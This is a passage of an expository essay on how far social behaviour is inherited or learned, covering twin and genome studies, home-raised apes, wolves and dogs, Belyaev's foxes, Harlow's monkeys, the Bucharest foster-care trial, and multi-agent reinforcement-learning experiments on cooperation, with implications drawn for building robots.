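| Age 7, parents' reports of prosocial behaviour | 60–69% |
| Ages 7–9, parents' reports of prosocial behaviour | 45% |
| Ages 7–9, parents' reports of empathy | 59% |
| Ages 7–9, behaviour in a task | no significant influence |
| Childhood, comforting | 50% |
| Childhood, sharing | 24% |
| Childhood, helping | none found |
| Japanese adults, reports of their own altruism | 51% |

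The task was a computer ball game in which children could throw more often to a player the others were leaving out. The twins came from the same Dutch group whose parents' reports gave the 45% and 59% figures. Social behavior looked substantially genetic in the parents' reports but not in the game.

One explanation is that a single game is a noisy measure. Hay, Paine and colleagues (2021), in *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior*, point out that parents and teachers draw on long experience of a child, while an experiment records the reaction to one situation on one day. Suppose a child's lasting tendency to be kind is 60% heritable but accounts for 30% of the differences in how children play the game on a given day. The heritability of the game score would then be 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%. If the shared home had no effect, the correlations would be 0.18 for identical twins and 0.09 for fraternal twins.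 In a group of about 250 pairs, chance typically shifts the gap between the two correlations by about 0.12, so the study could easily have missed a true difference of 0.09.

In the Dutch study, the two parents' ratings of prosocial behaviour correlated at only about 0.5, and their ratings of empathy at about 0.4, so the ratings must partly reflect the parent who gave them. The studies therefore support a genetic influence on how kind children seem to those who know them, but give much less clear evidence of how strongly genes affect what a child does on a particular occasion.

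A short observation of how much a child shares may even measure sociability rather than kindness. Hay and colleagues followed more than 300 Welsh families and held experimental birthday parties where the children met others they didn't know. At one year and at two and a half, the children who shared and helped more at these parties also hit and grabbed more, which Hay and colleagues attributed to general sociability. In reports from people who knew the children, kindness and aggression were unrelated at 18 months, and by three years the kinder children tended to be less aggressive.

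Genes could affect kindness by making some people more outgoing. Ando and Kawamoto asked 461 pairs of adult twins how often they had done things like comforting a friend or helping a stranger with luggage. The genetic influences on altruism partly overlapped with those on extraversion, especially for altruism toward friends and strangers, but a larger part was specific to altruism.

Only altruism towards strangers showed an effect of the home the twins had shared. A simpler analysis of the same data couldn't rule out that this effect was zero, so it needs confirming. If it holds, families have more lasting influence on how much their children help strangers than on how much they help family and friends. Nearly all the homes in a twin study give children company, language and correction. Such a study can't show what would happen without these, so a small effect of the shared home doesn't mean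 that upbringing is unimportant.

### Searching for the genes

Twin studies estimate how much genes matter but don't identify which ones. Early searches for specific genes tested a few likely candidates, mainly the oxytocin receptor gene. Bakermans-Kranenburg and van IJzendoorn pooled these studies in *A Sociability Gene?* (2014) and found that the gene's two most studied variants were not reliably linked to social behaviour. A later analysis linked one of these variants to empathy, so their role is still disputed, but nobody has found a gene with a large effect on how sociable people are.

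Newer studies search the whole genome. *Genome-wide analyses of self-reported empathy* (Warrier and colleagues, 2018) used data from nearly 47,000 customers of the genetic testing company 23andMe, who had answered a questionnaire on how well they recognise and respond to other people's feelings. Common genetic variants together accounted for about 11% of the differences in their scores. No single variant passed the strict statistical threshold that such studies use to avoid false alarms when testing millions of variants.

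Eleven per cent is well below the estimates from twin studies. Some of the gap may come from rare variants that the method doesn't capture, and some from twin estimates that are too high. The questionnaire also relied on people's ratings of their own empathy, which may be wrong. Still, the method compares strangers instead of twins, so it doesn't depend on whether parents treat identical twins more alike. The result therefore independently supports some genetic influence on empathy.

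The variants associated with low scores overlapped with those that make autism more likely, and the variants associated with high scores overlapped with those for schizophrenia and anorexia. This looks more like many small effects on how the brain develops than a set of genes for caring about people. In brain scans of the Dutch twins, genes influenced the size and thickness of all four regions that van der Meulen and colleagues had chosen for their role in social thought. Only one, the precuneus, showed a possible genetic overlap with empathy, and it was small, at about 9%. A robot builder can't tell from these findings which reward or circuit to copy.

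### Which parts have good evidence

The evidence that human social skill is partly inherited is strongest for attention. Newborns prefer to look at faces, eyes and the movement of living things before they have had much chance to learn how these are useful. There is also promising evidence that newborns prefer to watch acts of helping, but it comes from far fewer babies.

The most direct evidence that social drives are inherited comes from animals. In mice, for example, circuits in the hypothalamus make isolation unpleasant. Newborns' distress at one another's cries suggests that people inherit some kind of social drive too. Twin studies add little evidence on this point, because they examine differences between people and nearly everyone wants company. They are more useful for studying temperament, where they indicate that genes help make some people more outgoing or more easily moved by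 others' feelings.

No comparable evidence shows that children inherit specific norms. Children eat before their elders in some societies and after them in others, and a child can grow up to follow either custom. Genes might still make children eager to learn the local custom. It is also doubtful that children inherit finished social skills. Researchers still dispute whether newborns imitate, the largest test of whether infants prefer helpers did not confirm that they do, and eleven-month-olds struggle to judge someone who behaves slightly inconsistently. Nobody has shown that genes supply these abilities ready-made, but some may mature later with little teaching, as walking does, so their absence at birth doesn't prove that children learn them.

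Some behavior that appears early is uncooperative. Hay and colleagues cite a survey of 572 families in Québec in which parents said that 70% of 17-month-olds took things from other people and 15% hit them, though few did either often. The psychologist Richard Tremblay argues that children learn to control physical aggression but don't need to learn the aggression itself. If he is right, one thing families teach toddlers is restraint, which a robot with no urge to grab wouldn't need to learn in the same way.

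## What happens when upbringing and inheritance are separated

A robot raised by a family would have a human upbringing without a human inheritance. People have raised chimpanzees and wolves in a similar way. Conversely, some children with an ordinary human inheritance have spent their first years with hardly any care. These cases vary upbringing and inheritance much more widely than twin studies do, because twin studies compare humans who nearly all grew up in human homes.

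### Gua and Donald

In June 1931 the psychologist Winthrop Kellogg and his wife Luella brought a chimpanzee called Gua into their home in Florida. She was seven and a half months old, and their son Donald was ten months. Benjamin and Bruce (1982), in *From Bottle-Fed Chimp to Bottlenose Dolphin*, suggest that Kellogg got the idea from an article about two girls found living among wolves in India, who moved on all fours and howled at night. Most people attributed such children's behavior to low intelligence. Kellogg thought they were normal children who had learned what their surroundings demanded. He couldn't ethically or legally test this by leaving a human baby in the wild, so he brought a wild animal into a human home.

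Kellogg insisted that nobody treat Gua as a pet, which ruled out feeding her from a dish on the floor or scratching her behind the ears. For nine months the couple spent twelve hours a day, every day, looking after the two infants and testing them. They tapped both heads with a spoon, reporting a dull thud from Donald's and a sharper crack from Gua's, and tested memory, strength, obedience, fears and much else.

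Gua learned to respond to dozens of spoken phrases and imitated people's actions very well, but she never said a word or babbled as human babies do. Donald, however, began to imitate her bark at the sight of food when he was 14 months old, and later he barked for food without her prompting. At 19 months he had a vocabulary of three words, which the Kelloggs blamed on the hours of testing and his lack of other children to play with.

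The Kelloggs never explained why they ended the experiment. Benjamin and Bruce list exhaustion, Gua's growing strength and Donald's slow speech among the possible reasons. Donald copied Gua's sounds and she did not copy his, but with only one child and one ape, the study can't show whether this difference came from species or individual character.

### Viki, Washoe and Nim

Kellogg regretted that Gua had not come to him younger. Keith and Catherine Hayes got their chimpanzee, Viki, within days of her birth in 1947 and raised her as their child. They coached her to speak for years, at first by shaping her lips with their fingers, but she could produce only about four hoarse words, including "mama" and "cup". *A Longitudinal Assessment of Vocabulary Retention in Symbol-Competent Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* notes that part of the trouble was anatomical. A chimpanzee's failure to speak is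 therefore weak evidence about its mind.

Later researchers therefore used signs. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe, and then four more, among people who used American Sign Language and taught it as parents teach children. *Sign Language Studies with Chimpanzees in Sanctuary* describes the results as parallel to those in human children, including in vocabulary size and how the chimpanzees combined signs.

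Herbert Terrace of Columbia University reached the opposite conclusion with Nim, who went to live with a family in Manhattan in 1973, at about two weeks old. Nim learned around 125 signs, and Terrace at first believed that he was forming sentences, but changed his mind after studying video recordings. Nim's combinations of signs hardly grew longer over the years, he often repeated what a teacher had just signed, and he seldom started an exchange except to ask for something. Defenders of ape signing replied that Nim hadn't had a normal childhood either, since he had dozens of teachers and spent much of his time being drilled in a small classroom.

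*One Biology and the Status of Humans* (2025) reports the view that chimpanzees raised in human families learn a few hundred words but no grammar, and do not share food. It argues that other facts about their development could explain both. For a robot learning to cooperate at the dinner table, the failure to share food matters more than the failure to learn grammar, because passing food requires no grammar and chimpanzees are physically able to do it.

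### Do human-raised apes understand people better?

Apes are usually worse than small children at finding hidden food when a person points to it. In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) argue that such comparisons are weak evidence about inheritance. The apes typically grew up in institutions and took the tests in cages, while the children came from families where people pointed at things every day.

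Leavens and colleagues re-examined a study that compared eight apes with 48 children aged two and a half to three. On average, the apes did much worse than the children. But two of the apes, an orangutan called Chantek and a chimpanzee called Erika, had been raised among people, and they did about as well as the children.

The way researchers run a test can also create a difference between children and apes. In another study, about half of the one-year-olds pointed from where they were to a toy they couldn't reach, and none of ten apes did the same for food. But the food was six metres away, while the toys were less than two. When Leavens and colleagues offered food to 166 chimpanzees at distances more like those used with the children, about half signalled from where they were.

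Two apes selected after the fact are weak evidence, and both were years older than the children. Researchers still disagree about how deeply a human upbringing changes an ape. *What's Special about Human Imitation?* describes the strongest claim, that such an upbringing transforms the ape's mental development and produces abilities otherwise found only in people. A more modest claim fits the cases better. Living with people seems to help an ape understand pointing, which suggests that some of this skill comes from experience, but it didn't make Gua babble or give Nim a child's interest in conversation.

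### Wolves with more human company than dogs

Dogs descend from wolves that lived alongside people for thousands of years, so a wolf puppy raised by people has roughly a dog's upbringing without a dog's inheritance. In 2021 Hannah Salomons, Brian Hare and colleagues compared 44 dog puppies with 37 wolf puppies. People cared for the wolves for 12 or 24 hours a day from the age of 10 or 11 days. The dogs stayed with their mothers for about six weeks and their littermates for about eight, and during that time they met people mainly for short routine care. Salomons and colleagues deliberately gave the wolves more human contact so that any advantage the dogs showed would be harder to explain by upbringing.

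In the main tests, a person hid food under one of two bowls, then pointed to that bowl or placed a marker beside it. A puppy that guessed would be right half the time. Dog puppies did better than wolf puppies, and the team concluded that domestication had given dogs a talent for cooperative communication with people that appears early in life.

Hansen Wheat, van der Bijl and Wynne (2022), in *Rearing condition and willingness to approach a stranger explain differences*, reanalysed the pointing results. Of the 31 dogs that took the pointing test, 18 had already moved in with human families. These older dogs beat the wolves, but the dogs still living with their litters did not reliably do so. Salomons, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Response to Hansen Wheat et al*, objected that the reanalysis had compared the youngest dogs with wolves of all ages. They compared 13 dogs still with their litters,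 whose average age was under eight weeks, with 13 wolves aged 12 weeks.

| Correct choices | Young dogs | Older wolves |
|---|---|---|
| Person points | 70.5% | 57.7% |
| Person places a marker | 85.9% | 56.4% |

The difference in pointing only just passes the usual statistical threshold, and only because Salomons and colleagues tested solely for an advantage to dogs. It would not have passed in a test that allowed for a difference in either direction. The gap with the marker is much too large to be likely by chance, and the critics' reanalysis doesn't address it. Moving in with a family also didn't improve the dogs' performance with the marker, since those still with their litters did better.

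The critics' other objection, that the wolves may have done worse because they were warier of strangers, is harder to answer. The dogs were about 30 times as willing as the wolves to approach a stranger, and the experimenters were strangers. Another 12 wolves were too nervous to test. A statistical model based only on how readily each puppy approaches strangers predicts its success at following a point as well as a model based only on species. Salomons and colleagues accept that their data can't separate the effect of species from that of wariness. They reply that both bowls were equally far from the person, and that wolves did as well as dogs in a memory test that required the same approach. But a wary wolf might still walk to a bowl while paying less attention to the person's hand.

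If fear explains why wolves follow human gestures less well than dogs, dogs may have inherited an ease around people that lets them learn more from the same contact, rather than a better understanding of gestures. Other comparisons partly fit this explanation. *Explaining Dog Wolf Differences in Utilizing Human Pointing Gestures* (Gácsi et al., 2009) found that hand-raised wolves at eight weeks struggled, bit their handler and were slow to make eye contact, yet those that could be tested followed a simple point as well as dogs did. At four months, the dogs were clearly better at following a brief point from further away. In *Wolves lead and dogs follow, but they both cooperate with humans* (Range, Marshall-Pescini et al., 2019), wolves and dogs with similar upbringings each worked with a person they knew to pull strings, and both species were highly successful.

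### 375 future assistance dogs

Emily Bray and colleagues looked for inherited differences among dogs. They tested 375 puppies, about eight weeks old, from an organisation that breeds assistance dogs and records which puppies are related. The University of Arizona's *Puppies are Wired to Communicate With People, Study Shows* (2021) describes the four tasks. In two of them, the puppy had to find a treat under one of two cups while a person either pointed to the right cup or put a yellow block beside it. The team taped a treat inside each cup so that smell wouldn't help. In the third task, a person recited a script in the voice people use with babies, and the team timed how long the puppy looked back. In the fourth, the team offered a treat in a sealed container to see whether the puppy would turn to the person for help.

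The puppies did better than chance with both gestures from the first trial and didn't improve with repetition, so they weren't learning the task during the test. Very few looked to the person for help with the container, although adult dogs often do. Genetic differences accounted for more than 40% of the variation in following a pointing gesture and in looking at the speaker's face.

Cimarelli and Range (2022), in *Is dogs' heritable performance in socio-cognitive tasks truly social?*, accept the estimates but question what the tasks measured. The finger stayed close to the right cup until the puppy chose, so a puppy could succeed by going to where something had caught its eye. In the talking task, the person was the only interesting thing in the pen to look at. Heritability was below 20% for all the other measures, including the task with the block, although reading the block and reading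 the finger should require the same social skill. The pointing task always came second, when puppies were more tired, so its high heritability might reflect how long a puppy can pay attention.

Cimarelli and Range also dispute that the puppies had little experience of people. Breeders had been asked to handle the puppies from their fifth day, and the puppies had daily human contact. Salomons and colleagues partly answer the question of attraction to hands. Their own young dogs touched the pointing hand before a correct choice in only 2 of 55 trials.

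Even if the tasks are social, the 40% applies to differences within one population of assistance dogs. It doesn't measure how much of the difference between dogs and wolves is genetic, for the same reason that heritability explains little about why people have five fingers.

### Breeding foxes for tameness

The best evidence that selection can change how an animal responds to people comes from a fox farm in Siberia. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for one trait, their reaction to a person approaching. Belyaev and Lyudmila Trut usually let about a fifth of the females and a twentieth of the males reproduce. They kept human contact short so that they would select for inherited tameness rather than the effects of handling. Trut reported in 1999 that 18% of the cubs were eager for human company by the tenth generation, whimpering for attention and licking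 the experimenters, and 35% were by the twentieth.

The team also separated inheritance from upbringing directly, by giving newborn cubs to foster mothers and moving embryos between mothers. Trut estimated from these experiments and from cross-breeding that genetic differences account for about 35% of the variation in the foxes' defensive response to people. Experience and chance may therefore explain much of the variation, but a 35% genetic share is enough for breeders to produce large changes if they select strongly in every generation.

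The World Economic Forum's *How do we obtain our social skills?* summarises a talk by Hare, who sees the foxes as a model of domestication in general. The tame foxes also developed floppy ears, curly tails and high levels of serotonin, and they used human gestures. Kathryn Lord and colleagues challenged part of this in 2019, noting that the foxes descended from animals that fur farmers on Canada's Prince Edward Island had been breeding since the late nineteenth century, and that some of the supposed by-products of Belyaev's selection, such as spotted coats, already existed there. This weakens the claim that tameness comes with a whole set of bodily changes, but not the evidence that the foxes' behaviour changed. However, selection may not have been necessary for reading gestures. Gácsi and colleagues cite a finding that fox cubs with enough human contact can follow simple pointing whether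 or not breeders selected their ancestors for tameness.

Belyaev's fox farm closely resembled the outer loop in Nikolić's plan. The breeders scored each fox, taught it very little, and bred the next generation from the highest scorers. Foxes already had circuits for fear, play and attachment, and these varied from one fox to the next, so selection could alter their strength. A robot builder lacks this advantage, because selection can't act on differences in social circuits among robots that have none.

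### Did humans domesticate themselves?

The anthropologist Richard Wrangham argues in *The Goodness Paradox* that something similar happened to our species, without a breeder. *AI, Pinocchio, and the Evolution of Conscience* sets out his argument. Once people had language and weapons, weaker men could safely band together to punish, banish or kill a violent bully. Over thousands of generations this reduced reactive aggression, the kind that flares up in anger. People remained capable of planned aggression, which the executions required. In this account, conscience evolved to keep people from doing things the group would punish.

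Robert Boyd gives culture a larger part. He argues that people copied the norms of those around them and punished offenders, which favoured anyone who could come to care about a norm for its own sake. Wrangham and Boyd agree that fear of exclusion and violent punishment was central. Neither account can be tested the way Belyaev tested his, because there are no undomesticated humans alive today to raise for comparison.

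If Wrangham is right, some of what humans inherit is not being quick to anger, and robots have that from the start. But calm machines could still plan harm, just as calm people do, so copying this part of human evolution would not be enough.

### Monkeys raised alone

The opposite experiment keeps the inheritance and removes the upbringing. In the psychologist Harry Harlow's laboratory, infant rhesus monkeys lived with two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and the other covered in terry cloth. *Adult Health and Early Life Adversity* describes how the infants spent far more time clinging to the cloth mother, even though the wire one supplied all the food. The monkeys seem to be born with a separate want for something soft to hold, whereas many people had assumed that a baby loves its mother because she feeds it. If monkeys are a fair guide, the result counts against building a robot with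 hunger alone and expecting affection to follow.

Infant monkeys raised with only a cloth mother did not become sociable adults. Harry and Margaret Harlow reported that such infants developed much more normally if they also played with other young monkeys for about 20 minutes a day.

Other infants were raised alone. *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience (EARE) on development* explains that monkeys in total isolation could not see, hear, smell or touch another monkey, while those in partial isolation could not touch others but could still see, hear and smell them. Harlow and colleagues reported in 1965 that monkeys isolated for their first three months were very distressed when they came out but soon learned to play. After six months of isolation, they played very little with others. After twelve months, they didn't play at all, and they defended themselves so poorly that the researchers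 cut short their meetings with normal monkeys.

These effects looked permanent until Stephen Suomi and Harlow paired monkeys that had been isolated for six months with normal monkeys only three months old. The younger animals clung to the isolates instead of attacking them, and later drew them into play. Within about six months the isolates behaved almost normally. Their capacity for social life had survived, but they needed a patient partner to bring it out. These experiments caused great suffering, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to approve the harshest of them today.

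### The Bucharest trial

Around 2000, many abandoned children in Romania were growing up in institutions where each staff member looked after many children, schedules were rigid, and children spent long periods alone. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project studied how living with a family would affect them. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes the design. Researchers recruited 136 children from six institutions, at an average age of 22 months, excluding those with genetic syndromes, fetal alcohol syndrome or abnormal head size. They drew names from a hat to place half with foster families the project had found and trained. The other half received "care as usual", which meant staying in the institution unless the authorities moved them. Another 72 children who had always lived with their own families served as a comparison.

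The institutionalised children who got a family were chosen at random, so the two groups should have been similar to begin with. In earlier adoption studies, families might have chosen the healthiest children.

In 2007, Charles Nelson and colleagues reported the IQ scores. In 2010, Anna Smyke and colleagues reported the findings on attachment, which is a child's trust in a particular carer.

| | Average IQ at 54 months | Securely attached at 42 months |
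|---|---|---|
| Assigned to foster care | 81 | 49% |
| Assigned to care as usual | 73 | 18% |
| Never in an institution | 109 | 65% |

Foster care improved attachment a lot and IQ less, but the foster children did not fully catch up on either measure with the comparison children, who had never been in an institution. When the children were four and a half, Mary Margaret Gleason and colleagues tested whether they would leave with a stranger who came to the door and invited them. Almost none of the comparison children went, compared with nearly a quarter of the foster children and over 40% of those assigned to care as usual. The children who had lived in institutions did approach people, but many had not learned to tell whom to trust.

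Some benefits of foster care lasted. *Normalization of EEG activity among previously institutionalized children placed into foster care* reported a recovery in the brain's electrical activity at a 12-year follow-up, and *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* (2024) found less irritability at age 16.

Children seemed to benefit more from earlier placement. Those placed in foster care before age two had an average IQ of about 85 at 54 months. Those placed after 30 months averaged about 72, no better than the children assigned to stay. Alisa Almas and colleagues found that children placed before about 20 months also had better social skills at age eight, as rated by their teachers. But the trial randomized only whether a child got a foster family, and age at placement depended on how old the child was when the trial began. By the time of the IQ test, a child placed at 12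 months had also spent 42 months in a family, compared with 24 for a child placed at 30 months. The figures therefore can't fully separate the effect of a sensitive period in the brain from that of more time in a better home.

The two groups' care also became more alike over the years. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* reports that most children in care as usual stayed in institutions until they were five, but many later went to live with families. By about 12, the children had spent between 4% and 100% of their lives in an institution. This probably makes foster care look less effective than it was. An independent review, *Interventions that address institutional child maltreatment*, found some risk of bias in all six of the project's reports that it assessed. Even so, this is the only randomised trial to have compared foster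 care with institutions, and the differences in attachment are large.

### From apes and orphans to robots

Unlike an untrained network, Gua came to her human home with a chimpanzee's voice, drives and timetable of growth. Her failure to babble shows what that inheritance lacked, but not what a more flexible learner would do in the same home. Current language models, trained on human records without being raised in a home, hold conversations that neither Viki nor Nim came close to. The results from home-raised apes are therefore too pessimistic a guide to how well machines can learn language.

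Studies of chimpanzees raised by human families may be too encouraging a guide to robots' motives. A young chimpanzee wants company and comfort, and a family can build on those wants even though they evolved for life among chimpanzees. A robot might have no such wants, just as a chess program running in a family's home would have none.

When Gua didn't babble, the Kelloggs couldn't give her the urge to and start again. Engineers could add a reward for trying out the sounds a robot hears, restore the robot to its first day, and send it to the same family again. They could also restore a badly treated robot from a copy made before the mistreatment, whereas the children in Bucharest had to recover from what had already happened to them. A robot has a sensitive period only if its designers reduce its ability to learn with age, or if early learning happens to make later learning harder.

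Copying robots would also settle the kind of argument that has gone on for years about dogs and wolves. A team could put identical robots in a hundred homes, then repeat the trial with one drive changed, keeping age, training and the testers' behaviour the same. The families would be harder to hold constant, because people respond to how a robot behaves. If the changed drive made the robots smile more, parents might talk to them more, and the robots' upbringing would soon differ too.

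## Whether artificial agents learn to cooperate by interacting

Researchers can already run controlled upbringings of this kind with simulated agents, because they choose which agents a learner interacts with and how it is rewarded. Most of these agents learn by reinforcement, each from its own reward. The hardest tests are social dilemmas, where an agent can get more reward by not cooperating.

### Four agents and a pot of coins

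Four agents hold 10 coins each and decide at the same time whether to put them in a common pot or keep them. A bank multiplies the pot by 1.6 and shares it equally among all four, including any who gave nothing. If everyone gives, the pot grows from 40 coins to 64 and each agent gets 16. If one agent keeps its coins while the others give, the pot grows from 30 to 48 and each agent gets 12, so the one that kept its coins ends up with 22. If nobody gives, each still has 10.

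Economists call this a public goods game. *Learning Nudges for Conditional Cooperation* (2024) uses the same number of players and the same multiplier. Three players are modelled on people who give when others give, and the fourth is a learning agent that tries to nudge them.

| Number of others who give | Coins from giving | Coins from keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 14 |
| 2 | 12 | 18 |
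| 3 | 16 | 22 |

In every row, an agent earns 6 coins more by keeping its coins than by giving them. Each coin in the pot becomes 1.6 coins, but only 0.4 coins go back to the agent who gave it.

Suppose all four agents start by giving half the time, which earns each an average of 13 coins a round. Each agent averages 10 coins in the rounds when it gives and 16 when it keeps, so it learns to keep more often. As all four learn this, their average falls from 13 coins to 10. An agent that switches from giving to keeping gains 6 coins and makes each of the others lose 4, but its reward reflects only its own gain.

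Self-interested learners sometimes do better. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning*, studied agents that estimate from experience how much reward each action brings in each situation. When these agents took their surroundings into account, they cooperated more readily than agents that imitated others. Imitation has a weakness here because keepers always outscore the givers in their own group. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes such learning as substantially lowering the multiplier at which cooperation appears. Cooperation still requires a high enough multiplier, and nothing in the learning makes an agent value what the others get.

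### Adding a dislike of unequal shares

The economists Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, proposed that some people will give up money to avoid unequal outcomes. In their formula,

satisfaction = own coins − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which others are behind)

Both averages include all the other players, with zero for anyone who isn't ahead or behind. α measures how much a person dislikes being behind, and β how much they dislike being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, because people usually mind being behind more. They also assume that β is below 1, since at β = 1 a person would throw away a coin to be one coin less ahead of someone.

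If the other three agents give, an agent that also gives ends up with 16 coins, the same as everyone else. An agent that keeps its coins ends up with 22, but this is 10 more than each of the others has, so its satisfaction is 22 − 10β. Giving is better only if β is above 0.6.

If the other three keep their coins, however, an agent that also keeps has 10 coins like everyone else. An agent that gives has 4 coins while the others have 14, for a satisfaction of 4 − 10α. This is always less than 10, so a group in which everyone keeps their coins remains stable even if the agents strongly dislike being ahead.

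Most groups start somewhere in between. If each of the others gives with probability *p*, giving is better on average when

β × *p* − α × (1 − *p*) > 0.6

With α and β both at 0.8, *p* has to be above 87.5% for learning to strengthen giving. Two groups of identical agents with these settings can therefore end up behaving differently. If early experience happens to leave everyone in one group giving 95% of the time, learning then strengthens giving. If everyone in the other group gives 80% of the time, learning gradually ends it. The built-in motive makes cooperation possible, but whether these agents cooperate depends on their early experience.

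Under Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions, it also takes only one selfish member to prevent cooperation. If one of the four agents always keeps its coins, none of the others will prefer to give. Robot designers aren't bound by those assumptions. An agent with α = 0 and β = 0.95 would go on giving alongside one keeper, as long as the other two gave as well. But the keeper would then collect 22 coins every round at the givers' expense.

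### Paying to punish

People playing such games usually end up giving little. Fehr and Schmidt found that, across many experiments without punishment, an average of 73% of players gave nothing in the final round. They contrast this with an experiment by Fehr and Gächter that had four players and the same return of 0.4 on each coin. When those players could pay to fine one another, about 80% gave everything in the final round.

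The formula shows how fines can do this. Suppose taking a coin from somebody costs 0.2 coins, and three agents have given while one has kept. A giver can spend 2.5 coins to fine the keeper 12.5, which leaves them both with 9.5. This makes the giver poorer, but it will prefer this outcome if α is above 1.5. A selfish agent that expects the fine will give, because it would get 16 coins by giving and only 9.5 by keeping. One agent with α above 1.5 and β of at least 0.6 can therefore keep three selfish agents giving. A strong dislike of being behind makes cooperation harder in the game without fines, but supports it when agents can punish.

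### DeepMind's apples and wolves

In the coin game, cooperating is a single choice. A household robot would also have to learn how to carry it out, such as how to hold one end of a sofa while somebody else lifts the other. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) built two games in which agents had to learn both whether to cooperate and how to do it.

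In the game Gathering, two players collect apples worth one point each. A player can fire a beam at the other, and two hits remove that player from the game for a while. Hits earn no points, but the shooter has all the apples while the other player is gone. After 40 million steps of training, agents rarely fired when apples grew back quickly and removal was brief, but fired often when apples were scarce or removal lasted longer.

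In the game Wolfpack, two agents play wolves chasing prey, and a capture earns a larger reward if both wolves are nearby. The agents hunted together more when the bonus for a joint capture was larger and when they could share it from farther away. Some pairs met first and then hunted, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

Leibo and colleagues also changed the size of the agents' neural networks. Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering, where aiming at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and more cooperative in Wolfpack, where hunting together is harder than hunting alone. In both games, larger networks helped agents learn the profitable behaviour that was harder to carry out, whether or not it was cooperative.

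In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) added Fehr and Schmidt's formula to learning agents. The agents played Cleanup and Harvest, the five-player apple games in which Wang and colleagues also evolved rewards. Players could fine one another; the player imposing the fine lost 1 point and the target lost 50. Selfish agents did poorly in both games.

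Hughes and colleagues use "guilt" as shorthand for the dislike of being ahead and "envy" for the dislike of being behind. In Cleanup, two agents in groups of five guilty agents regularly cleaned the water, and the group collected many more apples. Envy didn't help there, because fining a player for not cleaning doesn't show it how to clean. In Harvest, where players only have to avoid overpicking, guilt helped a little and envy helped a lot. A single envious agent among five could stop the others from overpicking by fining them, though the fines used up much of what the group had gained.

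When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt signal in Cleanup, its benefit disappeared. A selfish agent has trouble learning that its laziness leads to a shortage of apples much later, whereas guilt penalizes the laziness immediately. Their theoretical analysis also suggests that guilt can sustain cooperation only if early learning happens to produce several cooperators, much as in the coin game.

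The designers chose the formula and strength of each feeling, and let every agent see a running record of the others' rewards. Agents with guilt were easy to exploit, so cooperation lasted only when nearly the whole group had it.

### A reward for influencing others

In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) gave an agent extra reward when its action changed what another agent was likely to do. This social reward didn't require agents to see one another's scores.

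Suppose a man meets a robot in a corridor. He steps left 90% of the time when the robot moves one way and 10% of the time when it moves the other way. If the robot moves each way equally often, he steps left half the time overall. The influence reward measures how far his chance of stepping left, given the robot's move, differs from that average. Here it is about 0.53 bits. If he stepped left half the time whatever the robot did, the reward would be zero.

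In both Cleanup and Harvest, groups with this reward eventually collected significantly more than groups without it. In Harvest, agents hardly learned anything useful without it. One agent in Cleanup learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so another agent that couldn't see that part of the orchard could tell from the movement that an apple was there. In a later version of the experiment, each agent learned to predict the others and calculated its own influence from those predictions.

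The robot in the corridor could earn this reward by standing aside for the man or by charging at him, since either could change his path. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may be able to influence others without cooperating. They expect influence through messages to be safer than influence through actions, because a listener that learns from its own reward can ignore messages that don't help it. But the listener has to be able to tell good messages from bad ones, and a small child talking to a robot may not be able to.

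These results didn't settle the matter. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, still call such dilemmas a significant challenge for learning agents.

### Sharing a world with an expert

In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025) tested whether simulated agents pick up good habits from capable others around them. Their game, Multi-Agent Craftax, resembles Minecraft. Players look for food and water, fight zombies, and earn a point for each of 22 achievements, such as making a stone pickaxe. Many achievements depend on earlier ones.

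Ye and colleagues trained expert agents, then put a new learner in the same world. The learner could see the experts all the time, for the first 50 steps of each episode, or never. When the experts were invisible, they still moved around and left useful tools behind, so the comparison isolated the effect of watching them. Some learners were also trained to predict information about the other players.

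| When the learner could see the experts | Average achievements | With the prediction task |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 15.44 | not tested |
| First 50 steps | 14.68 | 15.12 |
| All the time | 14.44 | 15.44 |

Seeing the experts did not improve the agents' scores. But the experts averaged only 15.84 achievements, so an agent that matched them would have gained just 0.4. Scores varied by more than one achievement in either direction, so the experiment could not have detected so small a gain. It therefore provides little evidence about how agents would do with a teacher much better than themselves.

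The agents also spent little time within sight of one another. When Ye and colleagues rewarded them for staying close, the agents did so but earned fewer achievements, probably because following another agent leaves less time for exploring and collecting things.

The agents did benefit from each other's presence in another way. In groups of four that all learned from scratch, agents were more likely to reach some of the harder achievements than agents training alone. They had built the crafting table they were using less than 10% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. An agent that finds a table doesn't have to make one. Similarly, a household robot may cook faster because someone else keeps the kitchen tidy, without learning to tidy it.

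### What it takes to learn from an expert

Agents can learn from others under the right conditions. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), by a DeepMind team, describes a simulated landscape with several coloured spheres. An agent earns a point for each sphere it visits in the right order and loses one for each mistake. Nobody tells it the order, which changes from game to game. With five spheres, it has a 1 in 12 chance of guessing correctly. A scripted expert knows the order and walks the route, but the agent gets no reward for copying the expert.

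Learning from the expert depended on several things that the designers supplied:

- a memory;
- an expert that sometimes disappeared, so the agent had to remember the route;
- an extra training task of predicting where the other player was;
- worlds that varied and became harder as the agent improved.

Without the expert, the memory or the prediction task, agents failed completely. Agents whose expert never disappeared learned to follow but not to remember.

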